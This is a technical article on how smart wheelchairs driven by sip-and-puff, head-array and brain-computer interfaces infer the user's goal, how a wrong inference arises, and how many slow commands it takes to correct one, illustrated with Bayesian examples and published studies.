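# Correcting a smart wheelchair's wrong guess about the user's goal through brain-computer, sip-and-puff and head-array interfaces

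## Wheelchair control by breath, head and brain signals

A smart wheelchair is a powered wheelchair with sensors and a computer that help its user steer. Most people who drive a powered wheelchair use a joystick. Some cannot, and instead drive with their breath, head movements or, mostly in research so far, brain signals. These interfaces are low-bandwidth, meaning they convey few distinct commands, slowly or with frequent errors. The wheelchair's computer has to infer what the commands leave out, and it can get this wrong.

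Suppose a user at a corridor junction wants the door on the left, but the wheelchair heads for the one on the right. This is misread intent, in which the wheelchair acts on a goal or command the user did not mean. The user may see the mistake at once, but can only undo it through the same slow interface.

### Breath tubes, headrest pads and single switches

A common reason for giving up the joystick is an injury to the spinal cord in the neck. Rupp (2014), in *Challenges in clinical applications of brain computer interfaces*, reports that about 55% of people with a spinal cord injury are tetraplegic (paralysed in the arms as well as the legs). In about 8% of patients, the injury is so high that they lose shoulder, elbow and hand movement on both sides. Cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, can have a similar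 effect. Rupp lists chin joysticks, breath tubes, voice control and eye tracking as substitutes, and the choice depends on what the person can still move. Users who depend on a ventilator have the fewest options, and the devices they can use may not work well for hours on end.

In sip-and-puff control, the user sucks or blows through a tube. A pressure sensor distinguishes sips from puffs and hard ones from soft ones, which gives four commands. In a common arrangement, a hard puff means forward, a hard sip means reverse or stop, a soft puff means right and a soft sip means left. Many wheelchairs can latch the forward command, so that one hard puff keeps the chair moving until a hard sip stops it. Without latching, the user would have to keep blowing for the length of a corridor. At a junction, a user who wants the left door gives a soft sip, but a sip that is too strong stops or reverses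 the chair.

A head array puts switches in pads around the headrest, typically one behind the head and one on each side. Pressing back drives the chair forward, and pressing sideways turns it. Three pads provide no direct command for reverse, so the user needs another switch, or a special tap on one of the pads, to switch between forward and reverse. The head array requires reasonable neck control, and a spasm can press a pad unintentionally.

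People with only one dependable movement can use a single switch with scanning. A display highlights forward, left, right and reverse in turn, and the user presses the switch when the direction they want lights up. The user can select each command with the same movement but has to wait for its turn. A press that comes slightly late selects the next direction.

These devices let people move independently, but Ezeh writes in *Shared Control for Wheelchair Interfaces*, a doctoral thesis on the head array and sip-and-puff, that such interfaces do not work for everyone and often cause frustration, fatigue and collisions. *Cursor control by Kalman filter with a non-invasive body–machine interface* reports that drivers with poor control of the upper body face a significantly higher risk of difficulties and accidents.

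### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI), also called a brain-machine interface (BMI), turns recorded brain activity into commands. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* points out that it may be the only way for a person with complete paralysis to control a wheelchair. Most research on brain-controlled wheelchairs has used EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up from the scalp, and three methods dominate.

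In motor imagery, the user imagines moving a body part, such as the left hand. Brain areas that control movement produce rhythms at roughly 8–14 and 15–30 cycles per second. Imagining a hand movement weakens these rhythms mainly over the opposite side of the head (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems*), and software can use that difference to tell left from right. The user can begin a command without waiting for a prompt from the machine, but learning to use motor imagery well may take months.

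The P300 method needs a display on which the options flash one after another in random order. The user attends to the option they want, often by silently counting its flashes. About 300 milliseconds after a flash of that option, a positive wave appears in the EEG, and software looks for the option whose flashes produce the wave. The designer can put any options on the screen, so a P300 user at the junction could pick "left door", whereas a motor-imagery user would ask for a left turn.

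The third method relies on the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). Each option flickers at its own frequency, and the user looks at one of them. The visual areas at the back of the brain respond at the same frequency, which identifies the option. Electrodes therefore work best at the back of the head, but Rupp warns that they can be uncomfortable there for someone who leans on a headrest.

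Rupp's review gives typical figures for the three methods. The last column shows the information transfer rate, which combines the number of options, the accuracy and the speed. One bit is a fully reliable choice between two equally likely options.

| Method | What the user does | Training | People who reach 90–100% accuracy untrained | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, two classes | Imagines one of two movements | Weeks to months | 6% | 4 bits per minute |
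| P300 | Attends to one flashing option | Minutes to under an hour | 73% | 10 bits per minute |
| SSVEP | Looks at one flickering option | Minutes to under an hour | 87% | 12 bits per minute |

At 4 bits per minute, a reliable choice between left and right takes about 15 seconds on average. In that time, a wheelchair moving at half a metre per second travels 7.5 metres and may be well past the junction. P300 and SSVEP interfaces are faster and far easier to learn, but they require the user to watch a display while the chair is moving.

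The software must also recognise when the driver wants to give no command, which is much of the time, and bits per minute don't measure this ability. Rupp calls this the zero-class problem and counts it among the major limits on practical BCIs, especially those that use motor imagery. A sip-and-puff tube registers nothing when nobody is using it, but the brain is always active, so a two-class motor-imagery classifier will assign a stray thought to one of its classes unless its designers have provided for a third state.

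Some designers use only two mental states and accept slower control. *Brain-Computer Interface application* (Ron-Angevin, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues, 2017) proposes a wheelchair of this kind, with a serial interface that works through sound. The method is similar to single-switch scanning, but the user imagines a movement instead of pressing a switch.

Implanted electrodes provide a better signal than an EEG cap. The skull and scalp blur the activity that reaches the cap, while microelectrodes in the cortex can record single neurons or small groups of them. According to *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface*, this blurring has left some EEG wheelchairs with delays of several seconds and others heavily reliant on machine intelligence. However, implants require brain surgery, and Mao and colleagues add that immune reactions and scarring can weaken or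 end an implant's signal.

Implants can be much faster. Xu reports in *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface* that a patient with an implant from the Chinese company NeuroXess reached 5.2 bits per second in standardised tests. That is 312 bits per minute, or 26 times Rupp's figure for SSVEP. The comparison is rough because it compares one patient's result with typical values from 2014, and neither number measures wheelchair driving.

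### From a command to a destination

Unlike an ordinary powered wheelchair, which carries out each command as it arrives, a smart wheelchair first compares the command with its surroundings. The sensors this requires need not be expensive. *EEG-Based BCI Control Schemes for Lower-Limb Assistive-Robots* describes a commercial wheelchair to which Carlson and Millán added sonar, webcams and counters that measure how far the wheels have turned. Many systems also hold a map or build one while driving. Software called a planner then computes a path around the obstacles and the speeds needed to follow it. Hossain and Hoque (2026), in *Advancing Assistive Robotics*, cite a standard wheelchair that another team fitted with a stereo camera, mapping software and a planner. In simulation, it passed through gaps 80 centimetres wide at half a metre per second. Its user still steered with a joystick, so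 the work did not address the harder half of the problem, which is working out what a user wants from only two or four commands.

In shared control, user input and the wheelchair's own planning together determine its motion. The computer's role can range from only slowing the chair before a wall to driving it to a room the user names. Ezeh's design lies between these, blending the command from a head array or sip-and-puff switch with the planner's output to produce motion that is safe and close to what the user asked for.

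For the planner to help with more than the next obstacle, it needs a destination, and the user of a low-bandwidth interface often has no quick way to name one. Goal inference is the step that estimates the destination, or the next manoeuvre, from the commands and the surroundings. The probabilities that the wheelchair assigns to the candidate goals are its belief. A standard way to update the belief is Bayes' rule:

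new belief in a goal ∝ (probability of this command if that is the goal) × (old belief in the goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to." The software computes the product for every goal, then scales the results so they add up to one.

As an invented example at the junction, suppose the user took the right door on nine of the last ten trips, so the belief starts at 90% for the right door and 10% for the left. A user heading for a door gives the matching command, and the interface conveys it correctly 80% of the time. The user now commands "left", and the interface conveys it correctly. The product is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the left door and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the right. Scaling these to sum to 100% gives 31% for the left door and 69% for the right, so a wheelchair that acts on the most likely goal turns right. A second "left" would raise the left door to 64%, provided the interface's errors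 are independent.

In this example the wheelchair received the correct command but inferred the wrong goal. A misread command can cause the same wrong turn, as when the user imagines the movement for "left" and the classifier returns "right", or when a spasm pushes the head against the right-hand pad. The two errors look the same to the user but need different remedies. A more accurate classifier reduces misread commands, but it does not stop a wheelchair from inferring the wrong goal from a correct command. If a user steers right for a moment to get round a trolley, software that treats every turn as evidence of the destination will assign a higher probability to the right-hand door.

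If a wheelchair without goal inference misreads a command and turns the wrong way, the user can correct it with a turn the other way. A wheelchair that infers goals can also get the destination wrong. If its planner has wrongly selected the door on the right, it may treat the user's next correction as noise and steer back toward that door. The user may then need several more slow commands to change its course. Some researchers hope to use the error-related potential (ErrP), the brain's response to noticing a mistake, as an extra signal that something has gone wrong.

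### What was in use by late 2026

People drive wheelchairs every day with commercial sip-and-puff switches and head arrays. Judging by published reports, wheelchairs that infer a destination from these devices' commands are still research systems.

Brain-controlled wheelchairs are also mostly experimental. The best-known recent EEG trial is reported in *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia* (Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues, 2022). Three tetraplegic participants trained three times a week for two to five months, SciTechDaily reported, and learned to turn left by thinking about moving both hands and right by thinking about moving both feet. Two of the three completed the final test, a drive across a cluttered hospital room, around beds and a room divider, according to Neuroscience News' *With Training, People in Mind-Controlled Wheelchairs Can Navigate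 Normal, Cluttered Spaces*. Tonin and colleagues credit both shared control and the users' learning, which together let people drive continuously with discrete, uncertain commands. The trial shows that this can work, but with only three participants it gives little evidence of how many people it would work for.

In December 2026, 今日闵行's *我想当9折的正常人”，他手搓脑控轮椅、“神经外挂”，站上脑机接口赛场* (2026), a local news report from Shanghai, profiled Wang Ning, an independent developer who has lived with paralysis for six years and built an EEG wheelchair without professional training in the field. The user thinks of a direction, and an algorithm handles obstacles and detours. Wang wants to sell the chair for under 50,000 yuan and says comparable chairs on the market often cost more than a million. If so, a few are already on sale, but at a price too high for most users. Wang still needs a team to turn the chair into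 a product.

The larger change since 2022 is in implants. *Wireless Cortical Brain-Machine Interface for Whole-Body Navigation in Primates* (Rajangam, Tseng and colleagues, 2016) showed that two rhesus monkeys could steer a robotic wheelchair with implanted electrodes. By the end of 2025, people with implants were driving wheelchairs too. China Daily's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids patients* (2025) describes a Chinese Academy of Sciences trial in which a man with a spinal cord injury received an implant in June 2025 and later drove a power wheelchair. He steered it through his neighbourhood with a delay of under 100 milliseconds between brain signal and movement, according to Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve progress in clinical trial of brain-computer interface* (2025). The team called this the first power wheelchair controlled by thought alone, but EEG users had driven wheelchairs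 years before, so the implant is what was new. Xu reports that the NeuroXess patient also later operated a wheelchair.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, followed in July 2026 with its own video, which IT之家's *马斯克脑机公司Neuralink展示新动态* (2026) describes. Participants in its clinical trial move a cursor over live video from a camera on the wheelchair. Moving the cursor up drives the chair forward, moving it down reverses, and moving it sideways steers. The further the cursor goes, the faster the chair moves. The cursor works like a joystick, since every command sets both direction and speed. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a tetraplegic participant with electrodes in two brain areas remotely drove a car, a Ford Mustang Mach-E, in closed test environments.

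If implants keep performing like this, their users will have much less need for a wheelchair that guesses their goal. A person who can steer continuously, with a tenth of a second's delay, can turn towards the left door themselves. But the wheelchair reports are announcements and news items about a few people, and none includes a count of wrong turns or collisions.

Access to brain implants is also limited. In July 2026 a patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive a commercially approved BCI implant, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). The people who have driven wheelchairs with implants did so in clinical trials. Tu (2026) reviewed the safety evidence as these devices began to move into homes, found small and sometimes overlapping patient groups and incomplete long-term follow-up, and would not call any type of implant generally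 safe.

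## How noisy commands lead to a wrong goal, and what reversing it costs

A wheelchair can head for the wrong door for four reasons. The decoder, the software that turns a breath, switch press or brain signal into a command, may report the wrong command. The user may give a command they did not mean. A correct command may fit several goals. Or the user may give no command, and the wheelchair may treat that as agreement.

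### Four ways to misread a user

Decoder errors are mainly a problem with brain-computer interfaces. Healthy users of the two-class wheelchair that Ron-Angevin and colleagues built reached accuracies between 72% and 100%. In *Evaluation of Switch and Continuous Navigation Paradigms to Command a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues, 2018), only 10 of 15 able-bodied volunteers met the criterion of 30% errors. The 80% accuracy used in the examples below is therefore plausible for someone who can operate such an interface at all.

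An EEG decoder can also miss a command, or detect one while the user is resting. Zhou, Menassa and Kamat (2025), in *Towards Probabilistic Inference of Human Motor Intentions by Assistive Mobile Robots*, recorded EEG while people imagined speeding up or slowing down. Speeding up was easier to distinguish from rest than slowing down was. Slowing down is the more urgent command when a wheelchair is going the wrong way, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding an emergency-stop button or a second kind of input for it.

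A user can also slip, for instance by blowing hard when they meant to blow softly. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) separates the physical action a person intends from the one the interface measures. The sensor measures the hard puff correctly, so a better sensor would not help. Software can try to infer the intended action, as Loke and Argall (2025) did for sip-and-puff control of a robot arm in *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*.

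Even a command that the user meant and the decoder got right may reveal little about the goal. Gopinath (2022), in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, gives the example of a robot hand in front of two objects. Moving the hand along one axis doesn't show which object the user wants, but moving it along the other does. Similarly, when a wheelchair user in a corridor could be heading for either of two doors, "forward" fits both and only a turn distinguishes them. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) applies this idea to robot arms, whose users can often control only one or two directions at a time. The software selects the directions in which the next command will reveal the most about the goal.

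Silence is the hardest case to interpret. The wheelchair may receive no command because the user sees it heading for the correct door, but also because the user is exhausted, their head has slipped off the pad, or the decoder missed their command. Ma, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BCI-Utility Metric for Asynchronous P300 Brain-Computer Interface Systems*, give figures for one person using a P300 typing system that could decline to make a selection. The person wanted to select something in 107 trials and nothing in 10. In 13 of the 21 trials where the software made no selection, the person had been trying to choose something. That proportion would be lower for someone who wanted to stay silent more often, as a wheelchair user would on a long corridor.

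### How commands change the belief

The Bayesian update is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability of one door divided by the probability of the other:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this command if the user wants the left door) / (probability of this command if the user wants the right-hand door)

If an interface conveys a choice between left and right with accuracy p, a "left" command multiplies the odds that the user wants the left door by p/(1 − p), and a "right" command divides them by the same factor. At 80% accuracy, the factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

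Suppose the two doors start equally likely. The user wants the left one, but the decoder outputs "right" twice. The odds in favour of the right-hand door become 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Two errors in a row happen 4% of the time at this accuracy, so someone who passes many junctions a day will run into this regularly.

Raising the belief in the left door to 94% means moving the odds from 16 to 1 against it to 16 to 1 for it, a factor of 256, or 4⁴. The decoder therefore has to report "left" four more times than "right". It gets one command in five wrong, and each error cancels a correct command, so the average gain per command is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, or 0.6. The user needs 4/(2p − 1) commands on average, about 6.7. Four commands are enough 41% of the time, but 18% of the time it takes ten or more.

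The original decision took far fewer commands than reversing it. The table compares three wheelchairs that start from even odds, receive commands with 80% accuracy and commit to a door once the belief reaches a threshold. The last column gives the number of commands needed to move the belief from that threshold on the wrong door to the same threshold on the correct one.

| Belief needed to commit | Chance of committing to the wrong door | Commands for the first decision, on average | Commands to reverse a wrong decision, on average |
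|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 5 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 94% | 1 in 17 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 98.5% | 1 in 65 | 4.8 | 10 |

Raising the threshold reduces wrong turns, but each one takes longer to correct. A belief based on past trips has a similar effect. If the user took the right-hand door on 90% of past trips, they need about 1.6 net "left" commands just to get back to even odds.

These figures assume that errors are independent. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that brain signals can be strongly correlated over time. If a loose electrode causes the first mistaken "right" command, it may well cause the second, so the software should not multiply the odds by four again.

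Researchers disagree about how much of the old belief the software should carry forward. Zhou and colleagues write the update in logarithms, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying, and then drop the old belief at every step. They worry that the software could mistake a chance fluctuation in the EEG for a wish to speed up, and keep reinforcing that reading after the user's intention had changed. Their design also scales each change of speed to the strength of the latest evidence. One correctly decoded command is therefore enough to correct a mistake. But if a wheelchair chose between doors this way, one misread command would also be enough to turn it, and at 80% accuracy about one command in five is misread. Zhou and colleagues built the method for controlling speed, where a small error does less harm, and had not yet tested it with people driving.

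The software in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2019) keeps the old belief but assumes a 10% chance at each step that the user has changed goals. If the junction wheelchair made this allowance once per command, two wrong commands would raise its belief in the right-hand door to 92% instead of 94%. Two correct ones would then put 77% on the left door, whereas the plain update would only return to even odds. With this allowance, the belief in a correct goal never gets above about 96%, however many commands agree. That seems a minor drawback for a wheelchair, which doesn't need near-certainty to choose a door but does need to be able to change course.

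### When the user gives no command

Under Bayes' rule, the effect of a missing output depends on how likely the designer thinks it is under each goal. Kim and colleagues model it as equally likely whatever the user wants, so it doesn't change the belief about the user's goal.

Gopinath compares how three other methods handle stretches without commands in a scene with two goals. A method based only on the distance travelled hardly changes its probabilities. A Bayesian method that allows for changes of goal drifts towards the long-run probabilities implied by its assumed switching rates, which are equal if a switch is equally likely in both directions. The last method returns to equal probabilities by design. If someone pauses for breath halfway down a corridor, the wheelchair's estimate of their goal would therefore stay almost the same under the first method but return to even odds under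 the last.

Treating silence as agreement is riskier than either. Suppose a designer assumes that users never object to a correct goal and object to a wrong one 80% of the time. Silence then has a probability of 1 if the goal is correct and 0.2 if it is wrong, so each silent interval multiplies the odds of the current goal by five, which is more than a real command does in the junction example. One silent interval would raise the odds of the right-hand door from 16:1 to 80:1, or almost 99%. If the user cannot respond at all, the silence carries no information and the correct factor is one. The assumption fails for the people who have most trouble with the interface, and most often when they are tired or unwell.

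A neutral belief doesn't make the wheelchair stop, either. Jain and Argall's software blends the user's command with the planner's:

motion = (1 − α) × user's command + α × planner's command

The planner's weight, α, depends on confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. The planner does nothing when the gap is below 30 percentage points, and α reaches its maximum of 0.7 above 90 points. With 94% on one door and 6% on the other, the gap is 88 points, so the planner has nearly its full weight. Under the formula, if the user then gives no command, the machine still moves towards the inferred goal at up to 70% of the planner's speed. Even if the user commands the exact opposite at equal strength, the machine keeps moving towards that goal, because the planner's command has a weight of 0.7 and the user's has 0.3.

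Jain and Argall's software also counts closeness to a goal as evidence for it. Their robot was an arm, but a wheelchair that used the same method could drive itself towards the wrong door and then count the shrinking distance as evidence that the user wanted to go there. It would be safer to count only the movement that the user's own commands caused.

### From commands to seconds and metres

We can convert commands into distance by assuming that each command takes three seconds and the wheelchair moves at half a metre per second. Three seconds is reasonable for an EEG interface. In *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, healthy participants took an average of 2.14 seconds to start closing a robotic hand brace by EEG, and tetraplegic participants took 1.90 seconds. A wheelchair user also needs time to look up, notice the error and decide what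 to do.

On these assumptions, the 6.7 commands that reverse the belief take 20 seconds, in which the wheelchair covers 10 metres. Only part of that distance is in the wrong direction, because a planner that always follows the likelier goal changes course as soon as the left door becomes more likely. That takes three net commands instead of four, which means five commands on average, or 15 seconds and 7.5 metres. If the user could give a command every second, the wheelchair would travel 2.5 metres before changing course.

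Stopping first would limit the damage, but it also takes time. *A Novel Feature Optimization for Wearable Human-Computer Interfaces Using Surface Electromyography Sensors* cites an earlier wheelchair with automated navigation that let users choose a destination quickly but took them 4.5 seconds to stop. At half a metre per second, the chair would travel another 2.25 metres in that time.

### What the information transfer rate leaves out

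*Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* gives the standard formula for the information transfer rate. For N options and accuracy P, each selection conveys

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)] bits

and if a selection takes T seconds, the rate is 60B/T bits per minute.

For a choice between left and right at 80% accuracy, B = 1 − 0.26 − 0.46 = 0.28 bits. One command every three seconds then gives 5.6 bits per minute. Rupp's typical figure for two-class motor imagery was 4 bits per minute, so assuming three seconds per command is, if anything, a little optimistic. The information per command drops steeply as accuracy falls. At 70% accuracy a command conveys 0.12 bits, less than half as much as at 80%, and at 50% it conveys nothing.

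*Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* (Speier, Arnold and Pouratian, 2013) lists the assumptions behind the formula: all options are equally likely, each selection is independent of the last, and every wrong option is equally likely to replace the intended one. None of these holds for wheelchair commands, because people go straight on more often than they turn, one turn affects which turn makes sense next, and some commands are easier to confuse than others.

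Speier and colleagues also show that the rate can rise when people make mistakes. In their example, people type the same ten characters in ten minutes and correct every error, which takes two extra selections each time. With 36 options on the screen, someone who makes no errors scores 5.2 bits per minute, while someone who makes and corrects five errors scores 6.2, because the ten extra selections count as information. A driver who took a wrong turn and used several commands to correct it could raise their score in the same way.

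### What it costs to undo a mistake

A more useful number is how many selections the user makes for each correct result, including the ones that clear up errors. Ma and colleagues derive it for a typing system with a backspace. Let n be the average number of selections per correct result. The user always makes at least one. With probability 1 − p it is wrong, and the user must then select "undo", which takes n selections on average because it can go wrong too, and after that the original option, which takes another n. So

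n = 1 + (1 − p) × 2n

which gives n = 1/(2p − 1). At 80% accuracy the user needs 1.7 selections per correct result, at 70% they need 2.5, and at 60% they need 5. The formula diverges at 50% because at that accuracy each selection is as likely to add an error as to remove one. Below 50%, errors pile up faster than the user can clear them. The same 2p − 1 appeared in the cost of reversing a belief, and for the same reason: it is the average progress per command once the errors have cancelled some of the correct ones.

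Ma and colleagues collected typing data from a single participant. When the participant wanted to select something and the software made a selection, it was correct 80% of the time. Each selection took 17.2 seconds, including a ten-second pause between selections, but getting a correct result took 34.3 seconds. Undoing errors raised the time to about 29 seconds. Most of the remaining increase came from the 12% of attempts in which the software made no selection and the participant had to try again.

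Mistakes are easier to correct in typing than in driving a wheelchair. The cursor stays in place until the user acts, and one backspace removes one letter. A wheelchair keeps moving unless something stops it, so its position changes while the user is trying to correct it. *NI-ACT* (2026) describes a related problem with brain-controlled robot arms. If the user controls the whole movement through brain signals, every correction must pass through the same noisy channel, and decoding errors accumulate along the path.

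Turning back can also take more commands than the original turn. For example, if one misread command sends the wheelchair through the wrong door, a head-array user with three pads may need three commands to get out: one to switch into reverse, one to back up and one to switch out of reverse.

If going back takes r correct commands, the 2 in Ma and colleagues' equation becomes r + 1, which gives n = 1/[1 − (1 − p)(r + 1)].

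| Accuracy | Bits per left-or-right command | Commands per correct result, if going back takes one command | If it takes two | If it takes three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 2.5 | 10 | never catches up |
| 60% | 0.03 | 5 | never catches up | never catches up |

If a wrong turn takes three commands to cancel, the user needs an accuracy above 75% to make any progress. Many of the people in the motor-imagery studies above would be near or below that limit. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that every command misread during the recovery takes as many commands to cancel as the first wrong turn. Misreading "reverse" while the chair is standing still may waste only a few seconds. But the calculation also leaves out the distance the wheelchair travels before the user corrects the error, which can add commands.

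### Tests of goal inference with a joystick and a sip-and-puff device

Jain and Argall ran some of the most direct experiments on how well goal inference recovers from a wrong belief. They used a robot arm with six degrees of freedom, mounted in a laboratory, rather than a wheelchair, but the inference problem is similar. The user steers with a limited interface, and the software works out which of several objects they want.

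Jain and Argall first tested how well people could infer the goal. Twelve able-bodied volunteers watched the arm replay 30 movements that an expert had recorded with a joystick, in scenes with two to four objects. In eight movements, the expert had switched to a different object partway through. The volunteers named the object they thought the arm was heading for, and could change their answer or say they were not sure. They were right more often than wrong, but were unsure for much of the time. Jain and Argall's best method was correct more often, but the researchers still thought the volunteers' caution was worth copying, because help towards the wrong goal is usually worse than no help.

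The same volunteers then steered the arm themselves while four inference methods ran on their commands:

- Amnesic inference looks only at which object is closest at that moment.
- Memory-based inference looks at the whole path so far and asks which object it would be an efficient route to.
- Jain and Argall's simpler Bayesian method updates a belief from the distance to each object and allows for a change of goal.
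- Their fuller method adds the user's commands, comparing each one with what the planner would do for each object.

The fuller method has a setting for how rationally the software expects the user to act. The higher it is, the more strongly the software weighs each command as evidence of the user's goal. Lowering it to allow for noisy commands protects against slips, but the user then has to give more commands to correct the software's wrong belief.

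Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, extended the test to sip-and-puff. The participants were 24 uninjured people and six intended users of the technology (four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy). Half of each group used a three-axis joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device. Neither interface can control all six degrees of freedom at once, so participants had to switch between control modes, three for the joystick and six for the sip-and-puff device. They did four tasks, three that involved fetching objects and one that involved pouring and putting things away. They completed every goal, and in one extra trial per task they changed their goal partway through and the time of the change was logged.

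The change-of-goal trials are the closest thing in these studies to correcting misread intent. At the moment of the switch, the software assigns a high probability to an object the user doesn't want, and only the user's next commands can change that. All the methods did significantly worse in these trials. Jain measured performance with log-loss, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true goal, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Assigning the true goal a probability of 94% scores 0.06, while assigning it 6% scores 2.8.

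Memory-based inference did best when people kept to one goal, but it failed to recover when they switched goals, because its confidence came from the path already travelled, which still pointed to the old object. Jain's fuller method recovered better. In the change-of-goal trials, its log-loss was significantly lower than memory-based inference's for uninjured participants on both interfaces and for disabled participants using sip-and-puff. For disabled participants using the joystick, it was lower but not significantly so. Amnesic inference avoided overconfidence, but its confidence stayed low until the arm had nearly arrived, which is too late to be much help.

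Jain had expected goals to be harder to infer from sip-and-puff, which conveys far less information than a joystick. This held for the uninjured participants, whose tuned rationality setting was lower with sip-and-puff. But among the disabled participants, the joystick users' goals were often harder to infer. Jain attributes this to tremor or limited hand movement, which adds noise to a joystick signal, while a sip or a puff is a simpler act. With three people per interface, this only hints that an interface with fewer commands can give better evidence of the user's goal if the user can give those commands cleanly.

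Tuning the rationality setting to each person also gave significantly lower log-loss than using settings tuned to other people. A single factory setting for how much weight to give a command would therefore be wrong for many users.

Tasks took longer with sip-and-puff than with the joystick in every condition. Assistance based on either Bayesian method shortened the tasks and reduced mode switches for both groups, so goal inference was useful overall despite its errors. However, a robotic arm over a table can stay still while its user thinks, and the study did not measure how many commands or seconds a wrong inference added, which are the most important figures for a wheelchair.

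### Judging a decoder when the true goal is hidden

In these experiments, the researchers knew the true goal because they had set the tasks and logged each change of goal. In everyday use, the wheelchair has no such record and has to act on a series of uncertain decoder outputs. Kim and colleagues argue that the most accurate decoder may not be the best one for this situation.

Kim and colleagues start from the confusion matrix, a table with one row for each goal that shows how often the decoder gives each output when the user wants that goal. If two rows are identical, more outputs can't help distinguish those two goals. A decoder could be right 90% of the time overall and still have two such rows. A planner that follows the likeliest goal would then keep accumulating loss whenever the user wanted one of the two. If all the rows differ, even slightly, the outputs eventually distinguish the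 goals, and the expected total loss stays below a fixed limit. They prove this for a user who keeps one goal and a decoder whose errors are independent.

The time needed to identify the right goal depends mostly on the pair of goals that is hardest to tell apart. Kim and colleagues measure the difference between each pair of rows in the confusion matrix using Chernoff information, written Γ. The chance of still confusing the pair after t outputs is at most about e^(−tΓ), so a pair with a small Γ takes a long time to tell apart. A designer can add up these limits over all pairs to get a score before anyone drives the wheelchair.

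They tested the score in simulation, with a point moving towards one of several targets. The loss was how much farther the point was from its target than it would have been with a planner that knew the goal, added up over the run. Five artificial decoders all had 50% accuracy on four goals, but their losses ranged from 22.7 to 162.6.

An example with real EEG shows a larger effect but is less convincing. Two decoders for the same person each got 20 of 57 validation trials right (35.1%), yet their losses on new data were 11.3 and 108.8, a ratio of 9.6. The score had picked the decoder with the lower loss. However, that decoder was also more accurate on the new data, at 48.3% versus 34.7%, so some of the gap in loss may come from a difference in accuracy that 57 trials were too few to reveal. Kim and colleagues offer the pair only as an illustration.

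The score was most useful for comparing decoders that use different kinds of signal, such as muscle activity and arm movement. Among decoders with similar accuracy, it identified the worse one in about 77% of comparisons. For motor-imagery decoders that all used the same EEG features, the figure was 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A team choosing between two such decoders for a wheelchair can mostly go by accuracy, provided it also checks that no two rows of the confusion matrix are nearly the same. A decoder that almost never separates "left" from "right" will be unreliable at junctions, however well it recognises "forward".

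## Shared-control designs in brain-controlled wheelchairs

The consequences of a misread command depend on what one command makes the wheelchair do. In some designs a command changes the steering for a second, while in others it sends the chair across a room. Researchers tried both extremes and several designs in between from 2007 to 2022, mostly with EEG and in trials with a handful of people. The designs differ in how much the user has to specify and in how the user recovers from a mistake.

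### Steering filtered by context

In *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (2007), Vanacker, Millán and colleagues tested direct steering of a simulated wheelchair with two able-bodied volunteers who had never used a BCI. Twice a second, an EEG classifier gave probabilities for the commands forward, left and right. Each forward command raised the speed by half a metre per second, up to a limit of one metre per second, and the chair kept moving for up to ten seconds without another. Each turn command changed the rate of turning by about 11 degrees per second and lapsed after a second.

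Before a command reached the motors, software compared it with the surroundings. A laser scanner looked for openings wide enough for the chair, and each command got a second probability, P_env, depending on whether it led towards an opening. The software then multiplied the two:

P(command) = P_EEG(command) × P_env(command)

and carried out the command with the highest product.

In this invented example, the way ahead and the way left are open, and a wall blocks the right. P_env is 0.5 for forward, 0.5 for left and zero for right. The user wants to go left, but the classifier misclassifies the EEG and returns 0.5 for right, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for forward. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 0 for right, 0.15 for left and 0.1 for forward, so the wheelchair turns left. Vanacker and colleagues multiplied instead of averaging because the classifier sometimes gave the wrong command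 a very high probability, and an average could still let that command through.

This does not help a user who wants the left door when the right door is also open. Both turns fit the surroundings equally well, so the classifier's mistake reaches the motors uncorrected.

A single misread turn has little effect in this design, because it swings the chair by about 11 degrees and an opposite command half a second later can stop the swing. But a right-angle turn takes about five "left" outputs in a row, and the classifier often failed to pick the intended command. For one volunteer, it was right 57% of the time on the first day and 64% on the fifth. For the other, it rose from 47% to 63% by the third day and then declined. The volunteers also had to switch from one mental task to another to change direction, and the chair sometimes passed the opening while they did so. One volunteer began letting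 the chair run up to a wall, where obstacle avoidance slowed it down and allowed more time to choose.

Average speed was 18% higher with the filter for one volunteer and 23% higher for the other. On the second day, the first volunteer reached the goal within four minutes in 80% of runs with the filter and 40% without it. On the fifth day, the figures were 60% with the filter and 100% without it. These percentages are consistent with about five runs in each condition, so the fifth-day difference amounts to two failed runs.

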